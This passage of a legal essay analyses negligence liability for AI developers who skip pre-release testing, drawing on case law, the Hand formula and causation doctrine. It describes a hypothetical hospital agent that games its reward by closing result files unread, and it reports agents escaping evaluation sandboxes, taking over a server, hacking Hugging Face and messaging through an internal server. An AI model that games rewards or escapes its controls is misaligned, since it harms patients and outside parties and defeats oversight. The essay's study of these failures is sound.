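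### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate rare behaviour without running tens of thousands of trials. A request that usually gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers estimate that probability, p, for each request in a small sample and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of requests increases. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the score of the riskiest request in a much larger set.

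One method, which used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of its forecasts about misuse. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. In tests of this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that customers will make the same kinds of request as the testers.

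*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. It alters a model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common during the test, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the altered one. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the tests covered single answers from fairly small open models, and an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row would probably be harder to measure this way.

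OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour more directly, by replaying past conversations with a new model and counting how often the model misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares these forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that, in a study of roughly 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of about ten.

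Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a test of a thousand tasks would more likely than not have found nothing. The method needs records of similar past use, which the maker of a new product may not have. The hospital agent's developer could have run a supervised pilot and replayed the queues from it.

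### Loopholes nobody thought of

Larger samples and better forecasts do not help if the test leaves out the situation that causes the behaviour. A developer that tests an agent only on short queues will not discover that it skips files when the queue is long, even after a million trials. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model that works on tasks for long periods revealed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and later restored limited access. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, considers some such surprises inevitable until a model has been exposed to the full range of real use. A defendant could cite both sources to show that careful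 testing misses some failures. A claimant could reply that OpenAI's limited internal use was itself a test, and that it found the failures.

### What testing costs

The published testing costs are low. Ghosh spent $317.75 on model use for all the experiments in *Truthgate*. Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs, or a little over a dollar each. At that price, the 30,000 trials needed for a 95% chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 behaviour would cost about $34,000. These figures leave out staff time, which may well cost more, particularly if doctors have to classify the test results. Outside testing can also be quick. Apollo's work on Astra took three days, though Apollo thought that was too short for low rates of misbehaviour to be strong evidence.

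Some tests are dangerous to run. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's account of an evaluation from 25 to 28 July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, and knows of no resulting harm. The hospital agent's developer could test it without internet access, using a copy of the records system and old results with the patients' names removed.

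## Whether leaving out the test was negligent

The hospital agent's developer could probably have tested it for tens of thousands of dollars plus the cost of doctors' time. But no developer can run every possible test, and the law requires only reasonable care, so to prove negligence the patient has to show that a reasonably careful developer would have run this one.

### Comparing the cost of a test with the harm it avoids

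American lawyers usually approach that question through a case about a barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew readjusted the lines holding several barges to a pier in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and one of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Tugs with pumps were close enough that they could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame.

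Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reduced the owner's duty to three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula, but the court held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear part of the loss. The attendant could not have kept the barge at the pier, because the tug's crew would have ignored his protests, but he would have noticed the damage while somebody could still act on it. A developer tests an agent for much the same reason.

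P × L is the whole expected loss, and a test rarely removes all of it, so the cost of the test should be compared with the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million loss, an expected loss of $1 million. If a $400,000 test would cut the chance to 0.5%, it would prevent $750,000 of expected loss, and leaving it out is careless. If the test would cut the chance only to 1.5%, it would prevent $250,000, and the developer can defend leaving it out. Comparing the $400,000 with the full $1 million would wrongly make the developer careless in both cases.

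Modest changes to the figures can reverse the answer:

| What the test does | Expected harm avoided | Burden | Leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 0.5% | $750,000 | $400,000 | Careless |
| Cuts it from 2% to 1.5% | $250,000 | $400,000 | Defensible |
| Cuts it from 2% to 1.5%, but the loss is $100 million | $500,000 | $400,000 | Careless |
| Cuts the chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 0.5%, but delays release by ten days at $50,000 a day | $750,000 | $900,000 | Defensible, if all the delay counts |

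### The figures each side would dispute

The reduction in risk is the chance of harm without the test (p) multiplied by the chance that the test detects the problem (d) and the chance that the developer then fixes it (f). In the example, p is 2%, so d × f has to exceed 40% for a $400,000 test to be worth running. If the test catches half of such problems and the developer fixes 70% of those, d × f is 35%, which is slightly too low.

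The patient's expert would probably estimate p from published cheating rates, and the developer would object that a hospital queue differs from those tests. Logs from a pilot would be better evidence than either argument. The relevant loss, L, is the range of injuries that the developer could have foreseen, weighted by how likely each was. The patient therefore cannot use the cost of one terrible injury as if every unread file led to it, and the developer cannot use the typical unread file, which is normal and harmless.

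Leaving out the same test can be reasonable for the deployer and careless for the developer, because the developer can spread one test across all its customers. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $3 million injury at any one hospital, the expected loss is $3,000 a year per hospital, and a single hospital would not be careless to decline to spend $400,000 on a test. A developer with 200 hospitals as customers faces an expected loss of $600,000 a year, which is more than the cost of the one test that covers them all.

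The burden of delay is harder to measure. The developer will count the sales it would have lost during testing, but if hospitals would have bought a competitor's agent instead, the developer's loss would largely have been the competitor's gain. The developer has a better argument if the delay would have made patients wait longer for results, because that burden falls on people other than the developer. Even then, the patient can reply that the developer could have tested the agent without delaying results, by running it alongside hospital staff who still read every one.

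Claimants also have the advantage of choosing which test to complain about. The patient will name a single cheap test that would have caught the problem, but before release the developer may have had forty equally plausible tests to consider. At $400,000 each, they would have cost $16 million, and the fair comparison is between that total and the harm that all forty would have avoided. This seems to be the developer's best argument on cost. It is much weaker if the omitted test was an obvious one, and few such tests are more obvious than checking whether an agent rewarded for closing files has read them.

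A change in circumstances can also make an optional precaution necessary, as in Hand's example of a threatening storm. By the time OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, agents had already taken control of one of its servers, so p had risen sharply. The burden of checking whether the repaired environment would hold was probably some staff time and a short delay to an internal exercise. OpenAI had tightened access before resuming, but a jury could still find that a careful company would have tested the repair before relying on it.

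### When nobody else runs the test

The developer may say that its competitors did not test for this either. A claimant can answer with *The T. J. Hooper*, another case about barges. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. According to Hand (1932), the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no radio receivers. With radios, they would have heard the forecasts and sheltered in the Delaware Breakwater.

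Only one tug company supplied its boats with radio receivers, but the appeals court held the owner liable because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. The court reasoned that a whole industry might be slow to adopt a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required." It went further than it needed to, since some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no settled custom against them. Courts still follow its rule that custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not define it.

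Doctors are the main exception, because courts normally judge them by the customs of their profession. The Washington Supreme Court departed from this in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors had not tested for until she was 32. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The court still found the doctors negligent, relying on *The T. J. Hooper*, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed *Helling*, and the decision is contentious because testing everyone would be expensive. At $10 a test, finding one patient would cost $250,000, before counting false alarms, which is a substantial sum even if it may be worth spending to save someone's sight.

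AI developers have no comparable profession whose customs could bind a court, and their practice is still forming. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing results from tests for specification gaming when they released new models, and government institutes in Britain and the United States were checking their own evaluations for cheating by models. The hospital patient could cite this as evidence of what careful developers do. A small company that builds medical agents on someone else's model would argue that it is in a different trade, where nobody runs such tests. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, that argument is relevant but not decisive, particularly when the methods are public and cost little.

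### The duty to test in the case law

Courts disagree less than it seems about whether companies must test their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), Judge Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer "has a duty to test and inspect" its product. Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation for 33 years and died of the resulting disease. No manufacturer had ever tested how its products affected the workers who installed them. The court expected manufacturers to have an expert's knowledge of their field and to do research in proportion to the danger, without waiting for others to report a problem. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse itself by saying that METR or a government institute had not yet found the problem.

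However, the manufacturers in *Borel* were liable because they failed to warn, and they had not learned what to warn about because they had not done the research. Most courts that have since considered the question have held that a claimant cannot win on the missing research alone.

In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, Justice Reardon (1999), writing for a California appeals court, reasoned that a missing test cannot have hurt anyone if the product was properly designed and made and carried adequate warnings. Companies test to find dangers that they can then remove or warn about. Doctors had diagnosed Mildred Valentine with lupus about a year after she received silicone breast implants, although experts testified that she had shown symptoms before the operation. Two juries between them cleared the manufacturer on design, manufacture and warnings. In the second trial, nine of the twelve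 jurors thought it had tested or inspected carelessly, but only eight thought that this had caused her illness, one short of the number required. The trial judge entered judgment for the manufacturer, and the appeals court agreed.

Valentine's lawyers argued that long-term tests would have revealed dangers nobody else could have known. The court refused to base liability on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done". This was easy to refuse on the facts, because more than 30 later studies had found no significant link between implants and diseases like hers. A court may be more receptive when the claimant can show what the omitted test would have found. An expert can sometimes show this for an AI agent by rerunning it.

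Bexis (2010), a lawyer who blogs under that name about drug and device litigation, keeps a running list of decisions that reject a separate claim for failure to test. By September 2025 it had 151 entries from across the country, including *Thelen v. Somatics*, a federal appeals decision of that month about an electroconvulsive therapy device. The blog takes the manufacturers' side and lists only rejections, and several cases appear twice, once at trial and once on appeal. It mentions a contrary decision, *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug* (1973), in which a federal appeals court let a jury find that a drug company had tested inadequately, but a Pennsylvania court declined to follow *Hoffman* in 2010. Even allowing for the list's selectiveness, there is heavy authority against a separate claim.

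Courts still disagree over whether a jury may hear evidence about a manufacturer's testing. The highest court in Massachusetts held in *Vassallo v. Baxter* (1998) that evidence of poor testing is relevant to claims about design, manufacture and warnings, and a New Jersey court took a similar view that year in a case about a car's design. Both upheld verdicts for the claimant. In 2023, a federal judge in Georgia excluded testing evidence at a manufacturer's request, on the ground that Georgia has no claim for negligent testing. Excluding such evidence seems wrong when the claimant offers it to show why a danger went uncorrected, since that is what a design or warning claim is about.

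For the patient, this mostly affects how to present the case. The complaint should allege that the developer was careless in designing an agent with a reward for closing files and in releasing it without telling hospitals what it might do. The missing test then helps to prove both allegations. In *Drager v. PLIVA* (2014), a federal appeals court similarly described a failure to test as one act or omission within "an overall negligent sale".

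A separate claim for failure to test would add little and could hurt the plaintiff's case. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California court threw out a verdict because the jury had blamed the company for not testing a car but had found no defect in the car. Relying on a failure-to-test claim alone is also risky. Bexis (2007) observed that this claim fails once the failure-to-warn claim fails, whatever the reason.

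Claimants will also want to use a sentence in *Borel* that puts the burden on each manufacturer to show that its conduct was proportionate to its duty. Later courts have been unwilling to go that far. In *Theriot v. Danek Medical* (1999), the same federal appeals court rejected an argument that a claimant should reach trial whenever the manufacturer could not show that it had tested adequately, although the court was applying a Louisiana statute enacted after *Borel*. An AI developer with no test records is therefore in an awkward position at trial, but the patient still has to prove the case.

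### Safety frameworks, codes and the White House Accord

Because there is so little custom, the parties will look to written standards. Several exist, and they differ in who wrote them, what they cover and whether they are binding.

The most readily available standards are the safety frameworks that large developers publish for themselves, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If a developer promised a test in its framework and then skipped it, the patient can show the jury the promise. Courts generally admit a company's own rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard, partly because that would punish companies for setting ambitious rules. The frameworks also concentrate on extreme dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A company can follow its framework and still release a model with an everyday fault it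 didn't test for, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

The European Union's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, has a similar focus. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and asks signatories to evaluate them for risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code would not bind an American court, but a claimant could use it to show that the signatories considered such evaluations feasible. It would help Hugging Face far more than the hospital patient, whose injury came from an ordinary office task.

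The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, would help the patient more. It recommends measuring a system's performance in conditions similar to those in which people will use it. A developer that tested its agent only on programming tasks and then sold it to hospitals did not follow that recommendation. The framework is voluntary and names no particular test, so it could support an expert's opinion, but the patient would still need the expert. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has a more specific practice of searching transcripts for cheating, but it developed that practice to protect the accuracy of test scores.

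The newest candidate is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that it includes protections against unintended system access, a phrase that closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion.

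OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with standards for their internal controls due in January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Once those minimum standards exist, a signatory that falls below them will struggle to convince a jury that it took reasonable care. The standards cannot show what reasonable care was in July 2026, before anyone had agreed to them.

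Meeting the standards will help a defendant less than missing them will hurt it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves", and under *The T. J. Hooper* an industry cannot set its own legal standard. If an auditor confirmed that the company followed a release procedure with no test for gaming, the approval is weak evidence that the company was right to omit one. The audits may even help claimants, because an auditor who recommends a test in writing gives the company notice that it was needed.

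Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts treat an AI's safety architecture, meaning the safeguards built into it, as a proxy for the standard of care. This is attractive when a developer kept no test records, because an expert can still examine the product. But negligence is about the developer's conduct, which the safeguards can misrepresent. A developer may have tested thoroughly and still missed a weakness, or may have copied good safeguards from a competitor without checking that they worked.

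### Breaking a statute and complying with one

A statute can settle the question of care, unlike a voluntary standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the breach of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the legislature passed it to protect people like the victim from that sort of harm. When the breach is conclusive, which lawyers call negligence per se, the patient doesn't need to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done, because the legislature has already set the standard of care.

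Under California's version, in section 669 of its Evidence Code, a defendant is presumed careless if it violated a statute, ordinance or regulation, the violation caused the injury, the rule was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the victim belonged to the class of people the rule was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

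The requirement about the kind of event has defeated claims since the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). A shipowner had ignored an order to carry animals in pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the order was meant to stop disease spreading between animals, so the claimant could not rely on the breach.

The hospital patient would have the same difficulty with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it is aimed at catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and one patient's untreated cancer is not such an event. The patient could still offer the breach as ordinary evidence of careless practice, and the jury may decide how much weight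 to give it. The White House Accord does not qualify either, since it is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding regulation based on it.

Obeying the law, however, rarely protects a defendant completely. Van der Merwe and colleagues say compliance is typically necessary but not sufficient, unless the legislature provides otherwise. Legislatures usually set minimums, often years before the accident, and a developer may know about a danger that the drafters did not. A developer that filed every document California requires could still be careless if it ignored its own trial logs.

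The main exception arises when federal law overrides state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had approved through its strictest review. If the hospital agent had gone through that review, the patient's claim might fail even if the testing was poor. Most medical software reaches the market by easier routes, which generally do not bar such claims.

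### Hindsight and the absence of a professional standard

Jurors already know about the injury when they judge the decision not to test, and this knowledge makes the danger look more obvious than it was. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), some participants decided whether a city should pay for flood precautions. Others were told that a flood had happened and decided whether the city had been negligent not to pay for them. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of the second group found the city negligent. An instruction designed to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

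This is a serious objection to leaving the matter to juries, and it is stronger for AI because there is no settled professional standard to limit their discretion. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. A developer cannot look up which tests will satisfy a court, and two juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same release.

Courts can partly guard against hindsight by refusing to send a case to the jury if nobody had reason to suspect the risk. In *Rodriguez v. Stryker* (2012), which Bexis lists, a federal appeals court held that a company need not look for hidden dangers if neither it nor doctors had good reason to suspect them. This rule would have protected most developers from claims about reward hacking before 2016, but it protects them much less now that the danger is well documented.

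Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also helps defendants, because it prevents a claimant from proving negligence by showing that the defendant took a precaution after the accident. OpenAI built a test for attacks on surrounding systems after the Hugging Face intrusion. A claimant in federal court could not use that test to show that OpenAI had been negligent before the intrusion, but could use it to show that such a test was feasible if OpenAI disputed that. The rule's purpose is sensible, because companies would otherwise have a reason not to improve their tests while a lawsuit was possible.

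The lack of a professional standard is a fairly weak objection, because a court can judge negligence without one. Tug owners in 1928 had no agreed rule about radios, and the court decided the case by considering what a radio cost and what it would have prevented. Such uncertainty is normal when a technology is new, and it shrinks as courts decide cases and industries write standards. Until then, it burdens careful developers, who may run tests of little value because the tests would look good in court.

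Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Negligence law has never required people to eliminate risk, so if the developer ran every test worth running and the agent still closed the patient's file unread, the patient bears the loss. Some people will find that unacceptable, but they are objecting to the fault requirement itself.

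A developer's best protection is a record, made before release, of the tests it considered and its reasons for rejecting some of them. Such a record lets jurors see the decision as it looked at the time, but it can also backfire. In mock-jury experiments published by the economist W. Kip Viscusi in 2000, people tended to punish companies that had weighed the cost of safety against lives, even though Hand's formula requires much the same comparison. A jury should therefore respond better to a memo explaining that a test would probably have missed the problem than to one explaining that the expected deaths were too few to justify spending $400,000.

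## Whether the missing test caused the harm

A developer that carelessly leaves out a test is not liable for the patient's injury if the test would not have prevented it. Section 26 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Causation*, adopts this principle. Lawyers call it the but-for test because it asks whether the injury would have happened but for the carelessness. When the carelessness is an omission, the court has to work out what would have happened if the developer had run the missing test.

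Abraham (2013) points out in *Self-Proving Causation* that all evidence of causation is circumstantial, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the inference that running the light caused the injury is almost automatic. Inferring that a missing test caused harm takes several steps, and the claim can fail at any of them.

### From the test to the injury

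The hospital patient has to prove four things:

1. Detection: the agent would have closed results unread during the test.
2. Recognition: someone would have understood what the agent was doing.
3. Response: the developer would have fixed the agent or held back its release.
4. Avoidance: the patient's injury would not have come about another way.

Suppose the patient's expert estimates these at 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, each time assuming that the earlier steps went as described. The chance that the test would have prevented the injury is then

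0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52

which is just above the civil threshold of one half. If the chance of detection is 0.7 instead, the product is 0.45 and the claim fails. The whole case could therefore turn on whether the developer's test would have included long queues. If all four figures were equal, each would have to be above 84%.

Whether the missing test would have detected the specification gaming depends mainly on how often the agent misbehaves, so the patient needs some evidence of that frequency. In *Lindquist v. Ayerst Laboratories* (1980), a Kansas case on the list kept by Bexis, the court held that a claimant cannot succeed without proof of what the missing tests or inspections would have achieved. According to the article *Avoiding product liability claims*, most courts have held manufacturers liable where the court could identify a test that would have exposed the defect, but it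 is unclear whether the claimant has to prove that such a test existed.

A developer may argue that its staff would have carried on even if the missing test had warned them of the problem. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff learned that agents were exchanging messages through an internal server and advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that another warning would have changed nothing.

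The law limits a defendant's ability to avoid liability by arguing that it would have been careless anyway. In the English case *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor carelessly failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing trouble. She said that if she had attended, she would not have put a tube into his airway. The House of Lords held that the claim could still succeed if competent care would have required the tube. The claim failed because the judge accepted expert evidence that not inserting one would have been reasonable.

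By the same reasoning, the patient can prove the response step by showing either that this developer would have fixed the agent or that failing to fix it would have been careless. Few careful companies would sell hospitals an agent after seeing it close unread abnormal results. If the court treats the response as certain, the product is 0.57 even with the lower detection figure.

In cases about missing warnings, many American courts similarly presume that the user would have heeded a proper warning. Applying Missouri law in *Anderson v. F.J. Little Machine Co* (1995), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit explained that this presumption assumes a reasonable person will act appropriately on adequate information. It applies only if the person did not already have the information. The patient could ask a court to presume that a developer would have acted on a bad test result, though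 no American court appears to have adopted that presumption. It would not help against a developer that already knew of the behaviour, but the patient would then have a better claim, for releasing an agent known to be dangerous.

OpenAI's repairs in July 2026 show how a claim can fail because the missing test would not have prevented the harm. After finding that agents had taken control of its package server, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new research work, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt the server. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by another route. If a test had revealed only the original flaw and OpenAI had patched only that, the agents would probably have got out anyway. Hugging Face would do better to argue that a careful company would have stopped the evaluation or cut off the network completely.

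Whether the hospital patient's harm could have been avoided is largely a medical question, because the cancer may already have been untreatable when the results arrived. If the hospital had also disabled its alerts, even a careful agent's warning would have reached nobody, so the developer and the hospital could each argue that the other's failure made its own irrelevant. Under Section 27 of the *Restatement*, each of two independently sufficient causes counts as a cause, but the rule's application is less certain when both are omissions.

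### Whether jurors should multiply

In American courts, the judge tells jurors to decide whether the carelessness probably caused the harm. They answer that question as a whole and are not normally asked to multiply probabilities. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors compare the two sides' explanations and choose the more plausible one.

Courts have good reason to distrust invented figures. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor guessed how common features such as a blonde ponytail and a yellow car were, multiplied the guesses, and argued that only one couple in 12 million would match the robbers. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction because no evidence supported the guesses or showed that the features were independent of one another.

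Ignoring the arithmetic is also risky, because a jury could find each of the four steps 60% likely, and so "more likely than not", and hold the developer liable although the combined chance was only 13%. Florida's courts guard against this in civil cases by generally forbidding a party to build one inference on another unless the evidence for the earlier inference excludes any other reasonable one. That rule seems too strict for claims about a missing test, which all need a chain of inferences.

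Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works best as a check. A judge deciding whether a case should reach the jury, or a lawyer deciding what settlement to accept, should use it to make sure they are not drawing a confident conclusion from several steps that are each only moderately likely. The estimates must also account for how the steps are related. An agent that ignores every tenth result is easier to detect, easier to recognise and harder for its developer to excuse than one that ignores a result once a month. An expert who estimates each step in isolation will therefore tend to get a product that is too low.

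### Inferring causation from the risk

Courts sometimes let a claimant skip much of this proof. In 1989 a US Navy hospital's pharmacy gave Patricia Zuchowicz Danocrine, a hormonal drug, at twice the maximum dose. She took that dose for a month, developed a rare lung disease and died in 1991. The government admitted carelessness but denied that the overdose had caused the disease. Too few people had taken such a dose for a study to settle the question.

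Judge Calabresi (1998), in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, upheld an award of about $1 million to her estate. Two experts had testified that the drug caused the disease, but the estate also had to show that the excess dose was responsible, rather than the drug at a normal dose. One of the experts testified that the timing of the illness pointed to the overdose. According to the full opinion in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, a court may infer causation if the conduct was wrongful because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. The defendant must then produce evidence that its carelessness made no difference.

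The patient's case seems to fit this reasoning. A developer is careless not to check for unread closures because they can leave sick people untreated, and that is what happened. But Abraham, who doubts that *Zuchowicz* had a sufficient basis, describes limits that matter here. In the classic case, *Reynolds v. Texas & Pacific Railway* (1885), a woman fell on a railway's unlit stairs, and the court allowed the inference because the darkness had "greatly" multiplied the chance of a fall. Much careless conduct, however, raises a risk only slightly, and is careless because the possible harm is severe and the precaution is a small burden.

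It is often careless to leave out a test even though the test probably would not have prevented the harm. A developer is careless to leave out a $400,000 test that would cut the chance of a $100 million loss from 2% to 1.5%, because the test would reduce the expected loss by $500,000. But if the loss happens, there is only a one in four chance that the test would have prevented it, so inferring causation from carelessness would usually be wrong. If the test would cut the chance from 2% to 0.5%, the inference would be right three times in four.

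A developer that ran some tests may therefore be in a stronger position on causation than one that ran none. In *Fedorczyk v. Caribbean Cruise Lines* (1996), a passenger fell in a bath that had too few non-slip strips. She lost because she could not show that she had been standing on a bare patch. Abraham suspects she might have won if there had been no strips at all. Similarly, if the developer tested its agent on short queues, the patient has to show that the missing long-queue test would have prevented the harm.

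Much also depends on which past cases the court uses for comparison. In *Williams v. Utica College* (2006), a student blamed an assault on poor dormitory security, but the court could not infer that better locks would have kept the attacker out, because there was evidence that residents had committed earlier assaults. The hospital's developer could look for similar evidence that staff were missing abnormal results before the hospital began using the agent.

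A policy argument for easing the proof is that if claimants can never show what an omitted test would have found, a developer that never tests will never pay for the harm testing would have prevented. Abraham discusses this as a "recurring miss", a term he takes from the law professor Saul Levmore. He would weigh whether ordinary proof is impossible and whether another plausible cause exists. Ordinary proof is often possible for AI agents, because an expert can run the agent again. A court should be most willing to infer causation when the developer has made a rerun impossible.

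### Shifted burdens, lost chances and lost records

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a California decision, goes further than *Zuchowicz*. A father and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw it happen. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. Similarly, a test might prevent the harm and would also leave a record of how the agent behaved.

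The patient could reasonably argue that *Haft* applies, but might not succeed. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), the same court rejected a delivery worker's claim against an apartment complex where three men had attacked her, because she could not show that more guards or working gates would have stopped them. A judge might also distinguish *Haft* because the motel had broken a statute, whereas no statute required the hospital agent's test. And an expert can often recreate the missing evidence about an AI agent, which is impossible after a drowning.

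The older burden-shifting case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), is less useful because the uncertainty was about who had caused the injury. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye, so the court required each hunter to prove that his shot had not. The patient usually knows which developer made the agent, but not whether more care would have helped.

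Some states compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, but the Washington Supreme Court let his estate's claim proceed. Under *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), Massachusetts sets damages at the full value of the loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance.

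Suppose the year's delay cut the hospital patient's chance of survival from 45% to 20%, the patient then died, and full damages would be $2 million. Under the Massachusetts formula, the family would receive 25% of that, or $500,000. Under the ordinary but-for test, the family would receive nothing, because of every 100 such patients, 80 would die after the delay and 55 without it, so the delay would explain only 25 of the 80 deaths, or 31%.

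The rule covers lost chances of medical recovery, and courts have mostly confined it to claims against doctors and hospitals. A California appeals court rejected it in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). If courts extended it to missing tests, a claimant who showed a 45% chance that the test would have worked would receive 45% of full damages. That would give developers a more accurate incentive than the present rule, which awards this claimant nothing but awards full damages to one who shows a 52% chance. To be consistent, though, courts would also have to cut the second claimant's award roughly in half. Few courts are likely to make so large a change for AI cases alone.

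Lost records help the patient only in narrow circumstances. The federal rule on lost electronic evidence covers information that a party should have preserved, and a developer that never ran a test had no results to preserve. If the developer deliberately deleted logs of trial runs, the resulting presumption against it could help the patient prove detection and recognition, but the patient would still need evidence that a fix would have prevented the injury. The law professors Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, whom Abraham cites, would go further and hold a defendant liable when its conduct created the uncertainty about causation.

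### Why market share fits poorly

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market.

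An agent's records normally show which model was running, so the patient does not have that problem. METR estimated that in the Hugging Face attack about 95% of the agents ran OpenAI's internal research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The split hardly matters for liability, because OpenAI made and operated both models.

Market share would be a poor basis for dividing liability even if the records had disappeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, so a victim might someday face several suspects. But batches of DES were interchangeable, whereas models differ greatly in how often they cheat, so a company with half the market might have caused almost none of the harm. *Sindell* also wouldn't help the patient prove what a test would have changed, which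 is the patient's main difficulty.

### Measuring the difference with a rerun

A rerun can replace some of the guesswork with measurement. The expert runs the agent as the developer released it and records how often the harmful behaviour occurs, a rate called r₁. The expert then changes only what a careful developer would have changed after a proper test, such as the reward or the instructions, and measures the new rate, r₀. The attributable share is the proportion of the harm that the change would have removed:

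attributable share = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

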